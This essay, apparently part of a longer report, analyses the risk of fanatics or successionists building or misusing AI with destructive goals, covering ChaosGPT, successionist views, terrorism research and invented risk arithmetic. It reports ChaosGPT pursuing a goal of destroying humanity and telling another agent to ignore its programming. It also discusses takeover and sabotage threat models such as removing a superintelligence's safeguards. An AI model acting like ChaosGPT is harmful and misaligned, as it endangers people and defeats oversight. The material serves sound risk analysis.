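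Auto-GPT, a free program released at the end of March 2023, kept an OpenAI language model working without the user having to reply after each answer, as they would with a chatbot. The user gave the AI a name, a character and some goals. The program sent these to the model, which returned a plan and a command, such as a web search. The program ran the command, added the results to the text and sent everything back to the model for the next step. According to IFLScience, the AI was meant to break large goals into smaller ones.

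Vice's *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'* reports that the programmer modified Auto-GPT and ran it in "continuous mode", so it would keep running until it reached its goals. These included destroying humanity, global dominance and, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, immortality. The programmer told the model to play a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". The program could browse the web, read and write files, run code and consult other AI agents.

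ChaosGPT's first plan was to search Google for the most destructive weapons, write an article about them, and work out how to use them. The search led to the Tsar Bomba, a hydrogen bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. Futurism reports that ChaosGPT then tried to delegate some of the research to another agent, which replied that it stood for peace. ChaosGPT told the other agent to ignore its programming. When that didn't work, ChaosGPT went back to Google.

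ChaosGPT had no way to get a hydrogen bomb, so it switched to a goal that its output called "more achievable", controlling people through Twitter. The Decoder notes that the plan was to do this legally. It tweeted that "the masses are easily swayed". When Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* appeared, ChaosGPT's only effect on the world had been two tweets to an account with 19 followers. The account later reached about 2,600 followers, many of whom were presumably there because they found it funny.

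### Why nothing came of it

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) calls ChaosGPT a warning, and says it couldn't form long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. The Decoder says it ran on GPT-3.5, which was already out of date, although other reports link it to GPT-4. Neither model could have carried out a plan to destroy humanity. The goal was also a poor guide to action, because it is hard to tell a web search that brings humanity's destruction closer from one that doesn't.

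ChaosGPT came closer than Arya to having a goal. The program gave the model the same aims at every step, so the system as a whole kept pursuing them even though nobody had trained the model to. The second agent's refusal to help shows how shallow this was, since nobody had told that agent to play a villain.

We don't know whether the programmer wanted anyone to die. Someone who expected the plan to work would be unlikely to film it, so ChaosGPT was probably a stunt. It is therefore weak evidence that anyone met even the first of the five conditions. No later imitation seems to have become as well known, but that is weak evidence that nobody has tried, since anyone serious would have good reason to keep quiet.

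### What a better agent would change

In 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) recalls that when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened to blackmail and hack a philosopher in 2023, few people worried because it couldn't do either. The article argues that an agent can now do anything a person could do on a computer. That's a little too strong, but much closer to the truth than it was in 2023. The Hugging Face break-in showed that agents now have a good deal of the first two abilities Hendrycks and colleagues found missing, planning and hacking.

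Someone who repeated the experiment today would have to choose between a hosted model that might refuse and a somewhat weaker open-weight one. The task is also much longer than a day's work. An agent that gets each day-long step right 99 percent of the time has about a 37 percent chance of completing a 100-step plan, if every step has to succeed and the agent can't repair its mistakes. Real agents can repair some mistakes, but they would also face people trying to stop them, who have AI too. Most ways of killing large numbers of people also require someone to handle materials, and Aum's biologists failed at that.

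Critch and Tsimerman imagine a way around the problem of long plans. In their scenario, several groups that want to kill everyone rehearse the attack in a simulated world, training themselves and their AI systems until the plan stops failing. This would remove much of the real-world trial and error that exposed earlier plotters. But the simulation would have to predict accurately how police, governments and other AI systems would respond, and a group that had never carried out such an attack could not check whether it did.

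One motive in that scenario is to give AI a "fresh start" without humanity's flaws. Real people have argued for something related, but without calling for murder.

### The case for a successor

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. The idea is older than modern AI. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes an early version from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which "the children of our minds" flourish after we are gone.

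In his 2005 book *The Artilect War*, Hugo de Garis, who spent years trying to build artificial brains, predicted a political conflict over whether to build "artilects", godlike machines vastly more intelligent than people. One side, the Cosmists, would accept the risk that artilects might wipe us out, because they would see creating them as the most important thing our species could do. The other side, the Terrans, would fight to stop them. De Garis was drawn to the Cosmist view himself but feared that the conflict would kill billions of people. No organised movement called the Cosmists has tried to build an artilect.

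The most distinguished successionist is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on reinforcement learning. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because humanity has no single government or shared view that could decide how the world should be run, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He acknowledged that the successors might be augmented humans instead of pure AI.

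Sutton also has separate reasons for welcoming this outcome. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he calls AI the next big step in the development of the universe and says we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He compares AIs to children, according to excerpts from a Wall Street Journal essay in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Parents don't usually think it a tragedy that their children will outlive them and run things differently. He told Jacobin for *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that biological extinction is "not the point", because our understanding and consciousness could go on "without meat humans".

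Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly holds a similar view. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats the physicist Max Tegmark's account of Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, where Page argued that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. He thought it would be wrong to restrain digital minds and that we should let the best minds win. When Musk objected, Page reportedly called him a speciesist, the philosophers' term for someone who gives a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Accounts of the argument come mainly from Tegmark and Musk, who both disagreed with Page, so his own version might sound more careful.

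Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has done the most to organise people around the idea. He argues that the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", and has held an invitation-only symposium about it. Shapiro (2026) writes in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that Faggella thinks we have a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside. On this view, we should preserve "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life. Humans currently carry that spark, but a machine might carry it much further.

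### Objections

Even if the replacement of humanity by AI were inevitable, that wouldn't make it good. Death is inevitable too, and we still treat disease to postpone it. Even a fifty-year delay would matter a great deal to the people alive during it. Sutton's four steps are also less certain than they look, because countries with no common government have still agreed to limit some weapons.

The charge of speciesism is stronger, but it proves less than Page seems to have wanted. If an AI can suffer, running on silicon is a bad reason to ignore its suffering. That gives the AI a claim to decent treatment but not to our place, just as a brilliant and happy person has no right to the house of a dull and miserable one. Shapiro, a former successionist, still thinks there is no scientific reason why humans must always be superior to machines. He's probably right, but humans would be worth keeping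 even if machines were better at everything.

Sutton's comparison with children also overlooks some differences. Children inherit much of their parents' nature and don't normally kill their parents. We also know that children are conscious, but we don't know that AI would be. If the machines had no experiences, "the light of humanity" would have gone out. Bengio told Jacobin that people like Page and Sutton were "playing dice with humanity's future", and that he thought this should be a crime.

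Most people have never agreed to let AI replace humanity. Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, argued at Faggella's symposium that AI should be a tool for human flourishing. Ordinary voters would have been much easier to persuade than that audience. Faggella told Carson he was brave to enter the room, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* tries to explain why the idea spreads. People who build a technology that might kill everyone are under psychological strain, and they can ease it by believing that humans are cruel or stupid anyway, or that something better will replace them. One of its examples is a tweet in which Faggella says that "dumb apes forever" would be a bad ending for life on Earth. The explanation is plausible, but a comforting belief can still be true, so the other objections are still needed.

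### A worthy successor or any successor

For the orthogonality thesis, the most important difference among successionists is how much they think the successor's values matter. Faggella's word "worthy" implies that a successor could be unworthy. By his standard, a superintelligence that counted the sand on Boracay forever would presumably be a disaster, so he would need AI developers to solve much the same alignment problem that everyone else needs solved.

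"Let the best minds win" and Sutton's question, which Hendrycks and colleagues quote, "why shouldn't those who are the smartest become powerful?" sound closer to accepting any successor. But neither man would probably be content with the sand-counter. They more likely assume that a sufficiently intelligent mind would have admirable goals, which contradicts the orthogonality thesis. If Bostrom is right, a person who sincerely wants a magnificent successor but does nothing to shape its goals could get the sand-counter.

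The difference changes the last of the five conditions for a group. A group that would accept any powerful mind can just build the most capable system possible, without having to get a particular aim into the AI as a sect that wants a specific Armageddon would.

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) thinks the term "AI successionism" hides a larger group of people who object to alien machines replacing us but want our own descendants to upload their minds to computers and become "posthuman". Some of them expect ordinary humans to live alongside the posthumans. Torres calls this totally implausible, because the posthumans would have no use for us and would want the resources we were using. This is a serious worry about where such a future might lead, but it is much weaker evidence of what anyone wants. Torres's examples include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario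 Amodei, for writing that medicine might one day radically change human biology, though Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never publicly say that our species should die out.

Another view, handover, is that humanity should survive but let a benevolent AI direct its future. It became publicly disputed in November 2026. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, distinguishes it from successionism, which she thinks is uncommon, and describes an employee of a large AI company who expected handover but wasn't happy about it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover, which is her impression rather than a survey result.

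*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain under legitimate democratic control (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Williams thinks handover is still a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that AI companies know handover is unpopular but have no better plan for superintelligence.

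Supporters of handover care about an AI's goals because their plan depends on the AI being good. They would want very strong evidence of that before handing over control. But they could be wrong, and a society that had given up control might have no way to take it back.

### Whether money or designs followed

ChaosGPT's maker typed in a destructive goal but had almost no means of achieving it, whereas Page and Musk have had enormous means. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist quoted in *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, says that the people in the AI world who think we should get out of AI's way are few but hold positions "of great influence". If they used that influence to build a successor to humanity, they would already have the money and skill that sects lack, and it isn't clear that anyone would stop them.

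The best-documented effect of these beliefs on spending came from opposition to them. Musk has said that his quarrel with Page was one of his reasons for helping found OpenAI in 2015, so fear of successionism helped start one of the world's leading AI companies. There is no comparable public evidence that Page directed Google's money towards an AI meant to replace people.

Musk now sounds less opposed. In October 2026 he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", in a post reproduced in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026). A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. The psychologist Gary Marcus took this to mean that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. Teslo also thinks Musk has accepted the possibility. But Musk didn't say in the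 post what should happen to humans afterwards, and he has also backed technology to help human brains keep up with AI. The changes xAI is known to have made to Grok had nothing to do with succession.

Sutton comes closest to working directly on the kind of mind he welcomes. He is a research scientist at Keen Technologies, where he studies "human-like" intelligence, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes the aim as a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. A system that never stops learning could drift from the values its developers tested, so the design might well loosen the usual limits on an AI's goals. However, Sutton gives technical reasons for the design, and many researchers who don't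 want AI to replace humanity want the same thing.

Sutton's political views may have more effect than his engineering. He opposes centralised control of AI "based on fear/safety", and governments will listen if a Turing Award winner tells them this. But many people oppose AI regulation for ordinary commercial or political reasons, and nobody has shown that Sutton's views on succession changed any law.

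Hendrycks and colleagues quote Page, Sutton and the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in a chapter on malicious use, just after discussing ChaosGPT. The quotations show that some eminent people are untroubled by the idea of AI replacing humanity, but not that any of the three has released a dangerous AI or plans to. It's unfair to place these men so close to a program that was told to kill everyone.

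A founder who believed that the best minds should win could spend less on alignment and release models sooner, without ordering anyone to build a successor to humanity. This is the kind of influence to worry about, and it would be hard to see because an impatient founder with no such philosophy would do the same.

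## How likely is it? Arguments and estimates

Nobody has found a case of a group building an AI that shares its goals, so we can't calculate a rate from past successes. Any estimate has to come from arguments about the five conditions. The evidence is much better for groups using AI as a tool. Juelich has shown that Boko Haram uses chatbots in combat and daily life, so the open question about tool use is how much harm it will cause.

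### Why few groups would try

The most detailed sceptical argument is in *Existential Terrorism*, where the terrorism researchers Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) ask whether terrorists could wipe out humanity or cause civilisation to collapse worldwide. They find that several groups wanted to, but that their ambition "vastly outweighed their capability". They call the likelihood of success extremely low in the near to medium term. AI is only one of the weapons they consider, along with engineered germs and states' nuclear missiles.

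They think it almost certain that at least a handful of the eight billion people alive want to end the world. But one person would find that much harder than a group would, and the members of a group generally have to share a motive. An ideology that could motivate several capable people to end the world is much rarer than a lone person who would like to. Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest three such ideologies. One is "cathartic utopianism", the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one, although most people who believe this wait for somebody else to destroy it. The others are extreme environmentalism and strong negative utilitarianism.

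When they wrote, no violent group had openly adopted negative utilitarianism. In May 2025, a man who thought it wrong to bring people into the world bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing only himself. Investigators said he had asked an AI chat program about explosives. The case fits their argument fairly well, because he had the motive but no group, and he used AI as a tool for a conventional attack.

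Some of the people who most hate civilisation also hate technology, which further reduces the number of groups likely to want an AI. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse* draws on Mauro Lubrano's research on anti-technology extremists, who see technology as a threat to jobs, to human identity and sometimes to humanity itself. Someone with these beliefs is more likely to attack a data centre than to rent one. But hostility to technology doesn't reliably stop people from seeking to use it. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote a 1989 appeal in Earth First! Journal for research on a virus that would kill only humans. The writer warned that a less selective virus would be "just another technological fix", although the selective virus would be one too.

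Far more movements would also like to impose a doctrine than to kill everyone. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that someone who wanted to rule the world might release a superintelligence that he believed shared his ideology. So the first premise is strong for an AI meant to cause extinction but weaker for one meant to impose a doctrine.

### Skill, recruits and secrecy

The second premise is that fanatical groups are bad at difficult engineering, as Danzig's study of Aum found. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* adds that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. Unlike a chatbot subscription, research into giving machines lasting goals doesn't fit that description.

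Kallenborn and Ackerman are more cautious about superintelligence, because nobody knew in 2023 how to build it. Terrorists will struggle to get one if it takes a huge data centre and rare programming skills, but they might not if it takes a laptop and a connection to the cloud. The cost of frontier models suggests that the first superintelligence will need the data centre, but later copies could be much cheaper. Kallenborn and Ackerman put the immediate risk at zero, since no superintelligence existed, and expected it to rise once somebody built one and to keep rising as the knowledge spread. Their "extremely low" estimate therefore depends on the state of the technology as well as on the terrorists.

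They also warn against drawing too many lessons from failed attempts, because a successful one might look different. We know so much about Aum partly because it was careless and got caught.

A third premise is that fanaticism puts off talented people, who have safer and better-paid offers. AI may weaken this premise more than any other. An AI agent that writes code and runs experiments doesn't have to believe in the group's leader, and an agent running on the group's own machines can't resign or go to the police. AI could also weaken Kallenborn and Ackerman's argument about ideology, which holds only as long as ending the world takes several people, because someone with agents instead of colleagues wouldn't have to convert anyone.

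AI agents can currently do much of the programming, but a person still has to choose the experiments, notice when a result is wrong and obtain the hardware. An extremist who can't judge an engineer's work will also have trouble judging an agent's.

Finally, sceptics expect somebody to notice a big project. This is convincing for a gigawatt data centre but not for a few rented chips, and the people who notice may not act. Japanese police were slow to move against Aum. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal, describes how the CIA repeatedly warned the Bush administration about al-Qaeda in the spring and summer of 2001. Senior officials were so preoccupied with states such as Iraq that they didn't treat a non-state group as a serious threat. The same article also discusses the lessons of years of hype about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Governments have both underestimated and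 exaggerated such threats, so how worried they are isn't very good evidence of the risk.

### Attack, sabotage and side effects

A group might also cause a catastrophe without an advanced AI. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three pathways to existential harm, and AI appears in each.

In an *existential attack*, the group tries to destroy humanity, for example by releasing a hostile superintelligence, or to provoke someone else into doing so. This requires an extreme motive and extraordinary ability, and it is the pathway closest to the scenario of a sect with its own apocalyptic AI.

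An *existential spoiler* sabotages whatever is protecting us from another danger. Kallenborn and Ackerman's main example is a sympathiser inside NASA who wrecks a mission to deflect an asteroid, but they also mention removing the safeguards around a superintelligence. In that case the group would not have to pay for the AI, because a company or a government would already have built it. Kallenborn and Ackerman think many terrorist organisations might have the skills for this kind of sabotage. That seems to overestimate them if the safeguards are inside a leading AI company, where few people have the necessary access. The sabotage would also work only if the AI was dangerous without its safeguards and nobody could restore them in time.

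The third pathway, *systemic harm*, is a side effect of ordinary terrorism. A government might be so desperate to catch a terrorist group that it hurriedly removes the safeguards from a superintelligence and sends it to hunt them. The terrorists would need only to carry out a shocking attack. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) predicts nearly the opposite, that a major AI-enabled attack would lead to heavy-handed rules on safety filters and model distribution. A frightened government could do both, restricting the public's AI while loosening the limits on its own.

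For each pathway, Kallenborn and Ackerman rate how much motive and ability it requires, and how far it depends on circumstances. Pathways that depend less on circumstances tend to require much more ability. A crude assassination, for example, takes little ability but will destroy civilisation only if it happens to start a world war. This tradeoff is a useful check on alarming scenarios, since many of them make the attack easy by assuming that the rest of the world is already close to catastrophe.

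### How small a remainder is enough

One argument for concern comes from Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), which compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed, and a black one would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We haven't drawn a black ball yet, but Bostrom thinks this may be luck. He asks what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb out of common materials.

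In that world, Bostrom argues, it wouldn't help much that nearly everyone was peaceful. Any large population contains a few people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual". Threats of punishment don't deter them. If a weapon is destructive and easy enough to make, some of them will use it unless the authorities can stop everybody. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote a similar line from the astronomer Martin Rees about "millions of independent fingers on the button of a Doomsday machine".

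Bostrom's argument is sound but, like Bengio's warning about a recipe for rogue AI, it applies only if the technology makes mass destruction easy. Open-weight models are easy to get, but they can't destroy civilisation just because someone asks them to. ChaosGPT's maker found the same with an early hosted model. The worry is that models will become more capable and stay just as easy to instruct.

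His suggested remedy might also create a greater danger than the groups it is meant to stop, because stopping everyone in the residual might take extremely intrusive surveillance. Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that authoritarians could exploit surveillance adopted after a terrorist attack to build a totalitarian state.

### When ability no longer requires discipline

Amodei applies a similar argument to AI in "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026). Mass destruction takes motive and ability, and until now people have rarely had both. Somebody who could make a plague has probably spent years getting a doctorate, and has a career, self-discipline and plenty to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill thousands of people but lacks the patience and knowledge. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the expert's ability without the long training that tends to filter out people like him.

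The best evidence so far against Amodei's argument is the Boston laboratory trial, in which AI didn't make most beginners competent. But the trial tested models from 2025, and his argument is about future AI. Some loners already consult AI, as the clinic bomber did, though he chose a crude weapon.

Amodei is discussing AI as a tool, and his argument is weaker for an AI with goals of its own. A model can teach virology because virologists have written down what they know. But no company can yet reliably give a model a goal that it will keep in every situation, so a model would have to discover how to do this before it could teach a loner. If AI systems do solve this problem for companies that want trustworthy assistants, the solution might also work for someone with a terrible goal.

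### Cruelty and conviction

In "Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors" (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann focus on rulers rather than loners. They argue that people high in psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, have caused some of history's worst disasters after gaining power. People with these traits tend to seek power, and advanced AI could make their rule much harder to end. Althaus and Baumann recommend developing better tests for the traits and keeping people who have them out of powerful positions.

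A malevolent head of government or of an AI company would already have the money and the engineers, and might have nobody above him to stop the project. There are far fewer such people than extremists, but each is much more likely to succeed. But somebody who enjoys dominating people needs them alive, and would presumably want an AI that obeys him. Althaus and Baumann's argument is therefore mostly a warning about AI as a tool of tyranny.

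Fanaticism is a different problem from malevolence. Critch and Tsimerman imagine four motives for killing everyone: justice for past atrocities or harm to the environment, a fresh start with AI, mercy for people who suffer, and the thrill of ultimate power. Only the last resembles the traits that Althaus and Baumann want to screen for. The others are moral convictions that a gentle, honest person could hold, so a personality test that kept sadists out of an AI laboratory might still let in someone who believed that extinction would be merciful. These motives come from a fictional scenario, though, and aren't evidence that such employees exist.

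### The arithmetic

We can estimate a group's chance of success in a given year by multiplying its chances of meeting each of the five conditions: the chance that it wants such an AI, the chance that it can pay for one if it wants one, the chance that it can find the necessary skills if it wants one and can pay, and so on. Each chance assumes that the earlier conditions are met, because the conditions affect one another.

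All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a group has a 10 percent chance of seriously wanting an AI with its goals in a given year. If so, it has a 50 percent chance of being able to pay, then a 20 percent chance of finding the skill, a 50 percent chance of escaping interference and a 20 percent chance of getting its aim into a capable enough system:

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent a year

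None of the five inputs looks extreme, but the result is one in a thousand. The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. Halving all five gives about 0.003 percent, and doubling them all gives 3.2 percent, roughly a thousand times as much. Two reasonable people could easily disagree by that much without either making an obvious mistake.

If there are 20 such groups, each with an independent yearly chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(20*t*).

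| Each group's chance per year | At least one success in a year | At least one success in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003% (every input halved) | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% |
| 3.2% (every input doubled) | 48% | over 99% |

An 18 percent chance in ten years would be alarming, while 2 percent would be comparable to other unlikely disasters that governments plan for. Those rows differ only in whether we give each group a chance of one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, and nobody has the data to tell which is more accurate.

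The least realistic assumption is probably that the groups succeed or fail independently. All 20 would depend on the same open-weight models and face the same unsolved problem of giving an AI a lasting goal. Suppose we learn at the start whether someone will publish an easy method. There is a 10 percent chance that someone will, which gives each group a 1 percent chance of success a year, and a 90 percent chance that no method appears and every group fails. Each group's average chance in the first year is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of at least one success in ten years falls from 18 percent to about 9 percent. The danger is therefore less likely, but it would be worse if the method did appear, since we should then expect about two successes over the decade.

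The table also assumes that nothing changes for ten years, which seems unlikely with AI. If each group's chance started at 0.01 percent and grew by half every year, the ten-year figure would be about 20 percent instead of 2 percent. Better policing or stricter control of models could instead lower each group's chance.

The size of Bostrom's residual, the group of people who would end civilisation if they had the means, affects how many people try. If one person in ten million belongs to it, that is about 800 people worldwide. If each of them had a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding each year, the chance of at least one success in a year would be about 55 percent. If each had a one in a million chance, it would be less than 0.1 percent. The number of people who want to destroy the world is therefore of little use for estimating the risk until we know how difficult it is.

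### What forecasters have said

Published forecasts are mostly about AI as a tool. The best known is *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026. It contains nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. It is more useful for deciding what to guard against than for judging how likely an attack is, because its predictions are about how one would happen.

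Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and one of its authors, explained some of its findings to Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* A major event is one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper expects that a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. This is a cautious prediction, since it covers most of the models a terrorist could get, but it would be wrong if terrorists used a closed model with good safeguards or a model they had trained themselves.

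A group like Aum could meet the threshold, since its subway attack probably would have if deaths and serious injuries are counted together. The threshold also covers harm far short of the end of civilisation. The focus on cyber, biological and chemical attacks leaves out the kind of help that Boko Haram asked chatbots for. Breaking Defense argues that AI companies should treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and hire experts on them. That seems sensible, because most terrorists use guns and bombs.

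In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked biosecurity experts to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Both figures include accidents as well as attacks, and they concern AI that helps people rather than AI with its own aims.

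The median timeline in *AI and Biological Risk*, a forum post, was that AI could already help experts acquire and deploy biological weapons at the time, and would be able to help novices do so by late 2025. The Boston trial suggests that the forecast for novices was a bit early, but it doesn't settle the matter.

Two other forecasts are about AI as a tool, and they use words instead of numbers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that more conflict outside the great powers is "likely or probable" to increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, which combines how often terrorists try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The paper's confidence is moderate for AI that helps with planning and low for AI that helps with coordination. Its wording matches a scale used by British intelligence analysts, on which "likely or probable" means 55 to 75 percent.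 That is the chance of any increase, however small, so the expected harm could be tiny both before and after. CSIS expects extremists to adopt AI as it becomes part of ordinary software, and thinks the result will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to addressing AI with divergent goals. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Its 272 experts considered a category of AI with dangerous capabilities, which the study describes as low-probability but high-impact. The category includes weapons development, which a terrorist might request, and self-proliferation, which a system could do for its own ends, so a single rating covers both AI that serves terrorists and AI that pursues its own goals.

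In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI with the wrong goals) within a century at about one in ten. That figure covers every way it could happen, including honest mistakes at large companies, and Ord didn't say how much of it came from fanatics. The share he would attribute to them can be no more than one in ten, and is probably much smaller.

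### Would stronger systems contain a weaker one?

Even if a sect succeeded, its AI would probably not be the most capable in the world. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that this limits the danger of a takeover. If the best closed models are aligned, their developers will encounter each dangerous ability about six months before it appears in an open model, which gives them time to warn people and prepare. Once the open model catches up, defenders should still have the advantage. This argument concerns AI with hostile goals, and the essay treats people misusing obedient models as the greater concern.

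The defenders would also have far more computing power. A sect might run a few copies of its AI on rented machines, while governments and companies could run millions of copies of a better one to search for the sect's AI, patch software and trace the sect's money. A hostile AI would have to stay hidden from all of them while it collected resources.

The argument depends heavily on the companies' own best systems being aligned. If those systems were misaligned too, they might not protect us, and a few might even benefit from the sect's attack.

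A lead in AI also helps defenders only if people use the time it gives them. Hospitals and small firms can take months to install a security update, and attackers can study the update to find the weakness it repairs. Defending against a biological attack is even harder. A defender's AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but defenders would still have to test and manufacture it, then vaccinate billions of people, while the virus would spread by itself. A weaker AI that needed to succeed only once could do enormous damage before a stronger one contained it.

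Kallenborn and Ackerman quote the Irish Republican Army on this problem: "We only have to be lucky once." That applies to a single attack, but an AI that meant to take over the world would need to stay lucky for a long time while it acquired computers, money and human helpers without anyone tracing them, and one mistake might expose it. Stronger defenders therefore help more against an AI with a long plan than against a person with an obedient AI and one deadly weapon.

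The defenders would lose their lead if the sect stole the strongest model instead of downloading a weaker one. Their lead would also matter less if an insider planted the sect's goal in a model the defenders relied on.
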